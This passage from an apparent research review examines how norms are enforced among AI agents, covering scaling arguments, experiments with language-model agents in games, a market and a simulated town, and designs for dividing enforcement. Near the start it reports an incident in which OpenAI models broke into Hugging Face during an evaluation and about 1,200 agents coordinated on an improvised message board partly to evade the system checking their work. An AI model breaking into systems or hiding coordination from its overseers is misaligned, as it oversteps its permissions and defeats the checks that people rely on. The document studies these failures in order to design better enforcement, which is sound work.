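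Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that as populations of AI agents grow, agents observe a smaller share of each other's interactions. They expect trained agents to follow norms reliably only where somebody might notice a violation, so they predict that norms will erode where agents interact most and observe each other least. They do not measure this effect, and whether the observed share falls depends on how agents interact. Suppose that each agent can watch 10 interactions a day besides its own. If every agent deals with every other once a day, agents can watch at most about 20% of interactions in a population of 100 and 2% in a population of 1,000. If each agent instead has 10 interactions a day whatever the population size, the share that agents can watch does not fall.

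Baum and colleagues support their argument with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they improvised, partly to evade the system they expected to check their work. These agents escaped outside observation, but they could still share information with each other despite their numbers. The incident is therefore better evidence that a large population can hide from a third party than that its members can no longer observe one another.

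### Caseloads and strangers

Computer scientists and economists reach opposite conclusions partly because they assume that different things grow with the population. In the overload argument, the third party's caseload grows while its capacity stays the same. In the economic models, the share of strangers grows because agents draw partners from the whole population but learn about only a limited number of its members.

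Population size and how often the same partners meet can change independently. If a million agents each deal only with the same 20 partners, any two partners meet once in 20 interactions on average. Retaliation by the victim then requires a discount factor of 20/21, or about 0.95, the same as in a population of 21. The third party, however, has to handle nearly 50,000 times as many interactions as in that smaller population. For a similar reason, the limit that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues proved for ostracism, one violation per neighbour, doesn't depend on population size.

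| Change in the population | Third party | Agents enforcing the norm themselves |
|---|---|---|
| More agents, each with the same number of regular partners | Caseload grows in proportion | No change |
| More agents, with partners drawn from the whole population | Caseload grows in proportion | Victims meet violators less often, and warnings have to reach more agents |
| Same number of agents, but they leave and join more often | Same caseload, but more violators leave before a decision | More partners are strangers, and agents have less future business to lose |

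The last row shows that self-enforcement can fail even if the population doesn't grow. In a population of 50 where each agent has a 5% chance of leaving after every round, an agent stays for only 19 more rounds on average, too few for retaliation by one victim to deter violations. If the chance of leaving fell to 1%, the same 50 agents could enforce the norm without gossip or a third party.

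## Which kind of enforcement works better in experiments with language-model agents?

Three studies published in 2026 each tested several kinds of enforcement on the same language-model agents. They used short games for two or three players, a market with 18 traders and a simulated town with ten residents. In the games, mediators and automatically enforced contracts worked better than leaving agents to respond to each other's behaviour. In the market and the town, preventing violations worked better than punishing them.

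### Four mechanisms in the same games

For their CoopEval benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The instructions told every agent to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- A prisoner's dilemma in which two agents earn 2 each if both abide and 1 each if both violate. An agent that violates alone earns 3 and leaves its partner with 0.
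- A public goods game for three players, in which contributions grow by half before the game divides them equally.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who may keep all the returns.
- A traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. They would earn 5 each if both named 5, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

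The models played these games without any mechanism and then with each of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they get new partners every round and see those partners' recent records. Under mediation, they can delegate their move to a mediator whose plan they know. Under contracts, they agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

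For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a design and the agents vote on the proposals. Each agent then decides whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, and a contract takes effect only if every agent signs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could make a violator pay 2 to its partner. Abiding then earns more than violating, whatever the partner does. If the partner abides, abiding earns 2 and violating earns 3 − 2 = 1. If the partner violates, abiding earns 0 + 2 = 2 and violating still earns 1, because the two payments cancel.

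Repetition and reputation are forms of self-enforcement, since agents can only respond to what others have done. Mediation and contracts depend on a third party, which in these experiments is the software that runs the game. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everybody violates the norm and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average after a calculation in which more successful models become more common.

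| Mechanism | Who enforces | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The victim | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own games | Later partners | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the history of earlier partners | Later partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Software | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Software | 0.80 | 1.00 |

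The results behind these averages differed widely between games. On the same scale, repetition scored higher than contracts in the trust game (0.89 against 0.78) and came close to them in the prisoner's dilemma (0.77 against 0.84). But in the public goods game, repetition scored only 0.33, while contracts scored 0.88. One possible reason is that with three players, an agent that punishes a free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the player who did contribute.

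Weak incentives don't explain why repetition fell short. In the prisoner's dilemma, a violator gains 1 but loses 4 on average if its partner retaliates in every later round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under mediation and contracts. They prove the same for repetition and the richer version of reputation, provided the chance of further rounds is high enough.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators may be easier for models to understand. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Voting probably also helped, because a group needed only one good proposal. Tewolde warns that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism, and others could rank differently.

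### When successful models become more common

People are likely to use the agents that earn them the most, so Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if successful models gradually replaced the others. The calculation starts with equal shares of all six models. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it earns more than average against the current population and shrinks if it earns less.

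Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and the others exploited it. As its share of the population fell, the average payoff dropped from 0.07 to 0.02.

With mediation, selection instead raises the average score. GPT-4o often failed to delegate and scored only 0.24, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. As the models that delegate reliably become more common, they meet each other more often, and the average rises to 1.00. The same happens with contracts and repetition.

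Selection also removes most of the difference between the two kinds of enforcement. Repetition starts well behind mediation and contracts but ends at 0.99. Among the models that do best under repetition, retaliation between fixed partners works about as well as a third party. However, the calculation assumes that the models never change their behaviour, so it shows which of the six would spread but not whether an agent would learn to cooperate.

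### Why changing partners reduced cooperation

Cooperation was much lower under reputation than under repetition, although agents could see their new partners' records. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the Gemini models free rode or undercut their partner 50% to 100% of the time, so many agents had bad records from the start.

A good record also brought little benefit. Agents violated against a partner 80% to 100% of the time if it had violated in the previous round, as a reputation system requires. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Agents often mentioned uncertainty about the partner's intentions in their written reasoning, and never mentioned returning good behaviour.

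The models did worse with more detailed records, although in theory such records help agents recognise justified punishment. They scored 0.23 with the history of earlier partners and 0.32 without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more when records covered two rounds instead of three. They cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, too, although a calculating agent would then have less reason to protect its reputation.

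Tewolde notes that the agents in CoopEval had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. They also couldn't refuse a partner, as agents in RepuNet could, so they could punish a bad record only by violating the norm themselves. The low scores in CoopEval are therefore weak evidence against reputation systems that let agents refuse partners.

### A market with eight kinds of enforcement

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider range of mechanisms in a market of 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods and needs the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

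Agents can trade only with their neighbours, and each agent starts with seven to nine. In every condition, they can exchange messages and remember how past partners behaved. Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions and added hostile agents from round 51 onwards. The table shows the honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds.

| Condition | How it works | Who enforces | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
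|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software carries out or cancels trades that agents delegate to it | Third party | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties | Agents drop neighbours and look for new ones | Agents | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and then suspends offenders | Third party | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents warn each other and avoid cheats | Agents | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Software makes a party that breaks a contract pay the other 6 | Third party | 271 | 1,130 |
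| Reputation scores | Agents see a public score for every trader | Agents | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaint court | Software fines a cheat if another agent complains | Third party | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Agents pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | Agents | 189 | 685 |

Third-party enforcement and self-enforcement alternate throughout the table, so who enforces the norm does not explain the ranking. Mediation and cutting ties did best, and both stop a cheater from taking more goods. The two worst conditions require an agent to pay before anyone punishes the cheater.

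Mediation was free and required a single action. If both sides delegated a trade, neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen think the option to delegate discouraged cheating even in direct trades. Mediation also worked best against the hostile agents. Honest agents with access to the mediator earned more in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, while those with only messages earned 11% less. In further runs with more sophisticated hostile agents, the most damaging version lowered honest agents' total utility under mediation by 13%.

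In the complaint court, a complaint cost 1 to file. If it succeeded, the offender paid 5 and the victim received 3, for a net gain of 2. If it failed, the agent that filed it paid another 2 and lost 3 in total. With a probability *r* of success, filing pays if

2*r* − 3(1 − *r*) ≥ 0, or *r* ≥ 0.6.

The court decided cases by checking a public record of trades, so a genuine victim should have been almost certain to win. But Ng and Shen report that agents rarely took offenders to court, which they attribute to the court's fee and its fine for failed complaints. If they are right, the agents were more cautious than their payoffs justified.

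Ng and Shen attribute the failure of costly sanctions to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others. That alone should have left earnings about the same as with messages only, but agents earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agents had joined. Honest agents may have punished each other, since every unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 in total, or the threat of anonymous punishment may have discouraged trade. The complaint court raises the same puzzle, because it shouldn't reduce earnings if nobody uses it.

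These differences may also be partly chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The market is unpredictable enough that honest agents earned 14% more in one of the runs with more sophisticated hostile agents than in the original mediation run. The gap between mediation and cutting ties was only 15%, and several other gaps were smaller. The poor results for the complaint court and costly sanctions are less likely to be chance, because both were far behind the other conditions.

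### Why contracts did well in one study and badly in another

Contracts had the highest average in CoopEval but did slightly worse than messages alone in the market. In CoopEval, agents choose one contract for the whole game, and the software applies it automatically. In the market, two agents have to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let another 725 expire. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

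Agents also failed to deliver on some signed contracts, breaking 708 of the 3,330 that came due (21%). The compensation was fixed at 6, twice the value of a single unit, so it may have been too small to deter cheating on larger trades.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) supports the more favourable result. Its agents had to cross a board and bargain over resources, and they cooperated better with contracts than with ordinary trading. Contracts that could be run as programs worked best, though they may work less well where agents can't foresee every outcome. Together, the three studies suggest that contracts help if they are easy to agree on and software carries them out.

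### Prevention and sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin compared prevention with sanctions in a simulated town, CoordX World, in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). They based the town on the one in *Emergence World* (2026), where agents could break the rules without punishment. In the version of that earlier town run on Grok, fighting began within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. All ten agents died within four days, apparently from running out of energy rather than from the violence.

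CoordX World also has ten agents, all based on a newer Grok model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok as the hardest case. Each agent takes one turn per simulated hour and can talk, work, vote and recharge its energy. It can also punch or intimidate other agents, steal from them and burn down buildings, all of which count as crimes. The four studies comprised 79 runs, each lasting two or three simulated days.

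To prevent crimes, software checked every action before it took effect and rejected any of the four crimes. Agents attempted 124 crimes in the eight runs that used this rule in the first two studies, and none succeeded. The software also recorded every action with a digital signature that identified the agent. In three runs where it only recorded actions, there were about nine crimes per run, compared with 12 in runs without the record. Hyland-Wood and colleagues saw no meaningful difference because the number varied so much between runs.

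Preventing crime didn't solve the towns' other problems. One of the first three towns with prevention collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In some other runs, the rule allowed a limited number of each crime. In one such run, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. Such a rule also can't stop agents from misleading each other in permitted messages.

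For sanctions, agents could report a crime, and the software penalised the offender if the report counted as proven. In one version, proof came from witnesses, and the software decided at random whether a report that matched a crime was proven, using the rates at which Australian police take legal action, such as 49% for intimidation and 30% for punching. In the other version, proof came from the signed record, so every report that matched a crime was proven.

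One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. The table therefore also shows the crimes of the other nine agents. Each number is a total for five runs.

| | No enforcement | Sanctions, proof from witnesses | Sanctions, proof from the record | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes, reports only at the police station | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
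| Crimes by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| All crimes, reports from anywhere | Not tested | 154 | 118 | Not tested |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | Not tested | 28 | 11 | Not tested |

When agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, they reported only 43 of 267 crimes in the version with witnesses and 11 of 260 in the version with a signed record. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report from anywhere, in shorter runs of two days, and the agents reported about a third of crimes in both versions. Witnesses proved 42% of the reports in their version, and the signed record proved 92% in the other. The remaining 8% of reports in the signed-record version did not match any crime.

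Sanctions did not stop the offenders, who committed their next crime a median of one simulated hour later. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in these runs and committed 86% of the crimes. Anchor's reasoning shows that it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when sanctions were possible, and fewer still when proof came from the record. This may be because Hyland-Wood and colleagues told them, truthfully, that a reported crime "may be proven" in one version and "is always proven" in the other. The numbers are small, and the experiment can't separate the effect of better proof from the effect of the announcement.

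Reporting a crime was risky. In the runs with reports from anywhere, offenders committed crimes against agents that had reported them, 15 times in the version with witnesses and 17 times in the version with the record. Anchor's instructions may explain much of this. In the public goods games that Teo studied, agents that had just been punished were not noticeably more likely to punish others in the next round. But a town that relies on reports still puts the agents that make them at risk, which prevention avoids because it doesn't need reports.

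### Were the sanctions large enough?

Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay. A proven report cost it 210 points. With about 33% of crimes reported and certain proof from the record, the expected penalty was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69.

With witnesses, who could prove about 49% of reported intimidation, it was only

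0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34.

In both versions, the gain from a crime was therefore larger than the expected penalty. For the expected penalty to reach 80, the detection probability would have to be at least 80/210, or 38%. Agents would need to report 38% of crimes with proof from the record, only slightly more than they did, and 78% with witnesses. At the actual reporting rate, the penalty would have to rise from 210 to about 243 with the record and about 500 with witnesses.

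The sanctions in the experiment were too small to deter even a calculating agent. Prevention worked better than these sanctions, but the experiment does not show that larger ones would fail. A larger penalty might still have had little effect on Anchor, whose instructions encouraged conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call their test of deterrence "a hard test and a narrow one" because it mostly measured how one agent responded.

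### A dishonest host

In the first three studies, the software that checked actions and judged reports was never rigged. In the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which, the host, ran the town. In some runs, the host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its record and filed false reports against agents from the other organisations.

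They compared this with a shared record that each organisation checks for itself. An agent's action takes effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepts it. To prove a report, organisations other than the accused agent's have to find the signed entry for the crime. The table shows totals for five runs.

| Who checks actions and reports | Does an organisation cheat? | Crimes | False reports upheld |
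|---|---|---|---|
| The host | No | 0 | None filed |
| The host | Yes | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | No | 0 | None filed |
| Every organisation | Yes | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host was as effective as the shared record. The dishonest host let through 71 crimes, all by Anchor, and rejected all 42 complaints about them. Its own organisation suffered too, since 39 of the crimes were against Anchor's colleagues. With the shared record, the other organisations rejected every attempted crime and found no evidence for the false reports.

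These results follow almost directly from how Hyland-Wood and colleagues programmed the cheating and the checks. The experiment was more informative about how agents respond to a dishonest host. The researchers expected victims to stop reporting crimes or to strike back, but the victims did neither. Agents from the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host never upheld any. No agent proposed removing a member of the host's organisation. Agents like these would be unlikely to keep an enforcer honest by threatening to leave.

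The experiments tested the shared record against only some of the ways an organisation could cheat. An action needs the acceptance of every other organisation, so a dishonest organisation could also block lawful actions, but the cheating organisation in these runs never did. The agents also had no way to attack the record itself. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published all the data, which makes selective reporting less likely but doesn't replace an independent test.

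### Small populations and unlimited capacity

None of the three studies tests whether a third party can handle a large population. The games had two or three players, the town had ten agents and the market had at most 34, including the hostile ones. The enforcers were part of the simulation software, which could check every action immediately and free of charge. Mediation and prevention therefore involved none of the queues or unexamined cases that overwhelm a third party in the overload argument.

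The small populations also made self-enforcement easier. Agents in the market traded with the same few neighbours for many rounds, so they had time to learn whom to trust. Reputation in CoopEval was the only mechanism in the three studies that gave agents a new random partner every round, and it worked poorly even in a small population.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, studied gossip in populations of different sizes. Their language-model agents could give part of their money to a partner, and they programmed one agent to behave badly. With eight agents, gossip led to ten sanctions. With 64, it affected none of 945 decisions, because the agents making them had never heard anything relevant about their partners.

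They also ran larger simulations with simple rule-based agents, in which each victim told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard about its partner fell from 75% to about 1%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. In these simulations, the population at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents each victim tells times how long those agents remember it. Telling eight agents instead of four would let gossip work in a population twice as large.

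When Wu and Xiao replaced private gossip with a public record, agents had relevant information in about 93% of decisions, and the effect on behaviour no longer shrank as the population grew. The agents still did all the punishing, but they depended on a central record that showed every report to everyone. Like the enforcers in the other three studies, this record was part of the simulation and had no capacity limit.

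## Can the work of a third party be divided so that it scales?

A third party that enforces a norm has to observe what agents do, keep records, judge cases and sanction violators. Different parties could do different tasks, but the overload argument assumes that one enforcer does them all. The table shows four ways to divide the tasks.

| Design | Who observes | Who keeps records | Who judges | Who acts against violators |
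|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid monitoring | Agents, for a reward | The agents or a central bank | The agent that checks | The platform, by removing the content |
| Central record with peer sanctions | Victims | A judge | A judge | Other agents |
| A controller beside each agent | The agent's controller | The agent's controller | The agent's controller | The agent's controller |
| Local enforcers | An enforcer for each role or group | The same enforcer | The same enforcer | The same enforcer |

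### Paying agents to look for violations

Observing can be the largest task, because an enforcer may have to check many harmless interactions to find one violation. In the system that Alechina and colleagues analyse, agents post content online and check each other's posts for a reward. Suppose that violations are accidental and that a share *b* of all posts is bad. Each post then goes through these steps:

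1. The agent that wants to post gives one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. Agents with fewer than *k* tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post is good, it appears online and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post is bad, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

If one post in five is bad, *b* is 0.2 and the checker earns 5 tokens for each bad post it finds. That averages one token per check, which is also the price of a post. Since each post needs only one checker, an average agent checks one post for every post it submits, however large the population is.

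Agents pay the fees and rewards to each other, which keeps the number of tokens in circulation constant. If a central bank collected the fees and paid the rewards, that number would depend on the checkers' luck. Hardly anybody would volunteer to check if there were too many tokens, and many agents couldn't afford to post if there were too few. The violator doesn't pay the reward, because every agent would then need 6 tokens to post instead of one.

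Alechina and colleagues prove that if the agents are patient enough and the population is large enough, there is a threshold *k* such that no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating from it. When agents follow this threshold, they check every post, so no bad post appears. But it is also stable for nobody to check anything, so the operator has to announce the threshold and rely on enough agents to follow it.

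Checking every post isn't always worthwhile. Suppose that a fraction *b* of posts are bad, a post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, a check uses resources worth α, and a bad post harms the system by *C*. Checking prevents average harm of *bC* per post, but it uses α in resources and deprives agents of bad posts worth *b* on average. It is therefore worthwhile only if *C* is larger than (*b* + α)/*b*. If α is 0.1, *C* must exceed 1.5 when one post in five is bad, and 11 when one in a hundred is.

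### Why some deliberate violations remain

If agents gain by deliberately violating the norm, paid monitoring can't prevent every violation. Alechina and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose checkers catch every bad post. Bad posts then earn nothing, so agents stop submitting them. But checkers earn tokens only by finding bad posts, so they stop looking and report that every post is good. Agents can then post bad content without being caught, which contradicts the assumption.

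The system can still keep violations rare by checking posts at the rate given earlier, 1 − 1/κ. If a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one, κ is 2 and the system checks half of all posts. Half of the bad posts get through, so a bad post is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 on average, the same as a good post. If κ is 5, the system has to check 80%.

At these rates, agents are indifferent between good and bad posts, so something else has to determine how many bad posts they submit. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of bad posts, β\*, such as 1%, and pays checkers 100 tokens for each bad post they find. The system then checks a proportion 1 − β\*/(βκ) of posts, where β is the observed rate of bad posts. If β\* is 1% and κ is 2, it checks 75% of posts when the observed rate is 2%, and none when it is 0.5%.

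Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a system that encourages some violations is perverse. With a target of 1% and κ at 2, checkers catch half of the bad posts, so about one submission in 200 is a published violation. That rate may be acceptable for irrelevant advertisements but not for leaked medical records. A platform could plant harmless decoys to keep checkers looking, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

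Alechina and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with an average of two tokens each, a threshold of 5 and *b* set to 0.2. Over a million rounds, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the one their theory predicts. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, it approached the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent. With only 100 agents, the deviations were about ten times as large, but they think deviations of that size may still be tolerable.

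In another version, five agents each paid one token towards a reward, instead of one agent paying all five. This avoided sudden large losses but left more agents with no tokens and therefore unable to post. The simulations show that tokens keep circulating when agents follow the threshold strategy. They don't test whether agents would follow it, or how well the system would work if some agents deliberately broke the rules.

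### Collusion and shared accounts

Rewarding agents for finding violations gives them a reason to stage some. One agent could submit a bad post so that an accomplice can find it and collect the reward. Choosing checkers and payers at random makes this unprofitable. If 10 agents out of 1,000 collude, there is roughly a 1% chance that one of them earns the reward and a 1% chance that one of them has to pay it.

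New agents start without tokens, so even honest newcomers have to wait to post until they earn a token by checking posts or receive one by chance. If agents started with tokens, one could spend them, leave and return under a new name without ever checking anything.

Somebody also has to keep track of the tokens. Agents can do this without a central bank by each recording every payment and comparing records. In the simplest version, the system stops if any two agents disagree, so colluding agents gain nothing by lying. However, a single malicious agent can halt the system by lying about a balance. Alechina and colleagues suggest using established methods for reaching agreement among computers when some of them are unreliable. These methods work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if messages carry secure digital signatures.

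These shared accounts grow much faster than the population. If 1,000 agents each post once a day and all of them record every post, they make a million entries a day. A million agents would make a trillion entries a day, with each agent recording a million. Alechina and colleagues point out that a small group of agents could keep the accounts, or each agent could track only a few others. Both options reduce the work, but agents then have to trust whoever keeps their balance.

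Paid monitoring also covers only norms that forbid a single action, and it assumes that others can verify evidence of a violation almost instantly. It wouldn't settle a dispute over whether a seller delivered goods of the promised quality, which needs a judge.

### Central records and punishment by traders

A judge doesn't need the power to punish anyone. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, study the Law Merchant, a commercial code that medieval merchants developed for themselves. Its judges could do little to a merchant who had already gone home. In their model, a judge therefore settles disputes and keeps records, while the traders do the punishing. Each trade has five steps:

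1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two traders deal with each other, and each can be honest or cheat.
3. A victim can complain to the judge, but only if it made an enquiry in the first step.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse, and the judge records any refusal.

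Milgrom and colleagues assume that no two traders ever meet twice, so a victim can't retaliate. In their model, traders deal honestly with each other only if both have made an enquiry and neither has an unpaid judgment.

With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose that an enquiry costs 0.5 and that the discount factor is 0.9. A trader in good standing earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 per trade, while one with an unpaid judgment earns 1. Good standing is therefore worth 1.5 in each future trade, or 1.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 13.5 in total. If an enquiry costs *Q* and a complaint costs *C*, the compensation *J* has to satisfy

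(2 − *Q*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *J* ≥ max(2, *C*).

Compensation below 2 would leave the cheat with a profit, and compensation below *C* would give victims no reason to complain. If compensation were above 13.5, the cheat would rather lose its good standing than pay. The condition doesn't include population size, whereas retaliation by the victim alone, with the same discount factor, works only in populations of up to ten.

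The system can also work when costs are high. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade. An enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half the value of any compensation is lost in the transfer. A discount factor of 0.9 is still high enough to keep traders honest.

The rule about enquiries prevents a form of second-order free-riding, in which a trader saves the fee and leaves others to find out who has cheated. In this model, a trader that doesn't make an enquiry can't complain afterwards, so its partner cheats it.

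Compensation also lets traders recover from mistakes. A trader that cheated by accident could pay 2 and keep its good standing, whereas enforcers in the ostracism simulations never forgave anyone.

### How much work is left for the judge?

Consulting a central record takes less work than consulting a chain of former partners, because a trader asks in one place and learns only whether its partner has an unpaid judgment. If each agent has 10 interactions a day, the judge has to answer 10 enquiries per agent per day. Each answer is a simple lookup, so a software judge could publish copies of the record to share the work.

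The traders have taken over observing and punishing, but not judging disputes, which is harder to divide. In the model, nobody cheats, so the judge has no cases to hear. But in a large population, accidental violations could still overload the judge, as they could the enforcer in the earlier model.

Traders also pay for enquiries even when everybody is honest. At 0.5 per enquiry and 10 interactions a day, each spends 5 a day. Milgrom and colleagues argue that this is one reason states eventually replaced private judges. A state could seize a cheat's property or imprison him, so merchants no longer needed to investigate every partner, which saved them more as trade expanded.

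### Misuse of the record

A judge who controls traders' reputations can demand a bribe from a trader by threatening to report falsely that it has an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues show that refusing can be the trader's best response if it expects that paying once will lead to further demands. When the trader refuses, it gives up one trade, and the judge loses a fee and gets no bribe. This protection works even if the trader can't tell anyone about the threat, provided that future trade is valuable enough.

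It is harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a genuine unpaid judgment. The judge and the cheat both gain, and the cheat's next partner doesn't know anything is wrong. Milgrom and colleagues describe this as probably the most difficult kind of dishonesty to deter, and their model doesn't solve it.

Like a fine, a bad record deters only traders that can't easily return under a new name. According to Milgrom and colleagues, the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the 12th and 13th centuries, dealt with this by admitting only merchants in good standing.

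Dividing the record among several judges can create a similar loophole. A merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and then return to Champagne, where he was still in good standing. The model has only one trading centre and doesn't cover how news of cheating would reach another. Judges who divide the work therefore need to share their records and have a way to tell when they are dealing with the same trader.

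Historians dispute that the fairs relied on private enforcement. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are not evidence that a private record and a boycott were enough to support trade on that scale, although the mathematics of the model still holds.

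### A controller beside every agent

Another option is to divide the work by agent. Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* describes a system in which each agent sends and receives messages through its own controller, much like the governors in electronic institutions. All the controllers apply the same set of rules, called a law. Each controller keeps a record of its agent that the agent can't change, and it decides what to do with a message using only the message and that record.

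For example, suppose many agents share a database and the operator wants to limit the number of queries. Each controller stores its agent's remaining budget. When the agent sends a query, the controller checks that the budget is above zero, subtracts one and forwards the query. If an agent gives part of its budget to another agent, the giver's controller subtracts the amount before the recipient's controller adds it. Another rule can return an agent's budget to the operator if the agent makes no query for 10 seconds. No controller has to track how many queries other agents have made.

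Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that a central coordinator would need 2 milliseconds per message, so it could handle 500 messages a second for the whole population. A controller would need 1 millisecond each time it applied the law, but the sender's and the recipient's controllers both have to apply it to every message. Each additional agent therefore adds capacity for 500 messages a second, and 1,000 agents could exchange 500,000 a second. The prototype took 3.5 milliseconds per application, which gives about 143 messages a second per agent, but its capacity would also grow in proportion to the population.

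These estimates assume that all agents are equally active. An unusually busy agent can overload its own controller, which affects that agent and some of its partners. With a central coordinator, such an agent would slow everybody down.

Agents also need to know that their partners' controllers apply the same law. Each controller attaches a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the law, to every message. The receiving controller rejects the message if the code doesn't match its own. This detects a controller with different rules, but not one that somebody has altered to send the right code while ignoring the law. Where agents might cheat deliberately, Minsky and Ungureanu say that somebody has to certify the controllers and the machines they run on. The system then still depends on a third party, but that party doesn't have to inspect every message.

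Security also makes the system slower. A controller on the agent's own machine adds only about 2% to the delivery time of a long-distance message, but the agent's owner could tamper with the controller. Controllers that trusted operators run elsewhere add about 200%, compared with 100% for a central coordinator that isn't overloaded.

Controllers work best for norms that concern one agent's behaviour. They can't directly enforce a rule that no more than 100 agents may bid at once, because no controller has a count of all the bidders. Minsky and Ungureanu show that controllers can forward such decisions to a central agent, so they can enforce any rule that a central coordinator could. The central agent may become a bottleneck again, but controllers can limit how many messages each agent sends to it.

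The same limit could protect an enforcer that relies on complaints. In the earlier example, an attacker disabled enforcement by sending 4,500 false complaints a day. If controllers allowed each agent only ten complaints a day, the attacker would need 450 agents.

### Dividing enforcers by role or by agent

Some norms, like the earlier rule that sellers must ship within two days of payment, can depend on events that an agent's own controller doesn't see. Criado and colleagues handle such norms with two layers of software. Norm managers track which norms currently apply, and norm enforcers monitor the agents bound by them. Both receive reports of relevant events from anywhere on the platform.

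Suppose bidders must pay a deposit after an auction opens and before bidding starts. When the auction opens, the norm manager announces that the obligation applies. The enforcer looks up which agents are registered as bidders and waits for reports of their deposits. When bidding starts, it sanctions those that haven't paid. It also sanctions an agent that gives up its role as a bidder to avoid paying. The enforcer then announces the sanction so that other agents can avoid the violator.

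Criado and colleagues suggest dividing the work among enforcers by role or by group of agents. Division by role helps only up to a point, because a marketplace with a million buyers may have no more roles than one with a hundred. The number of groups, however, can grow with the population. In the earlier model, an enforcer that checked 1,000 interactions a day could deter violations among 1,000 agents, so 1,000 such enforcers could cover a million agents. Agents could pay for them in advance, as they do in pool punishment. Enforcers may also be easier to hold accountable in small groups, where the threat of leaving matters more.

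Local enforcers can miss violations that cross the boundaries between groups. If a seller sells the same painting to buyers in two groups, each buyer's enforcer may see only one ordinary sale. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith) describes systems in which several monitors share their observations, which could reveal the second sale. A designer could also assign enforcers to items instead of agents, so that one enforcer sees every sale of the painting. But that enforcer couldn't apply a limit on how much each seller may sell in total, so the designer has to choose the division to suit the norm.

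### Inconsistent judgments

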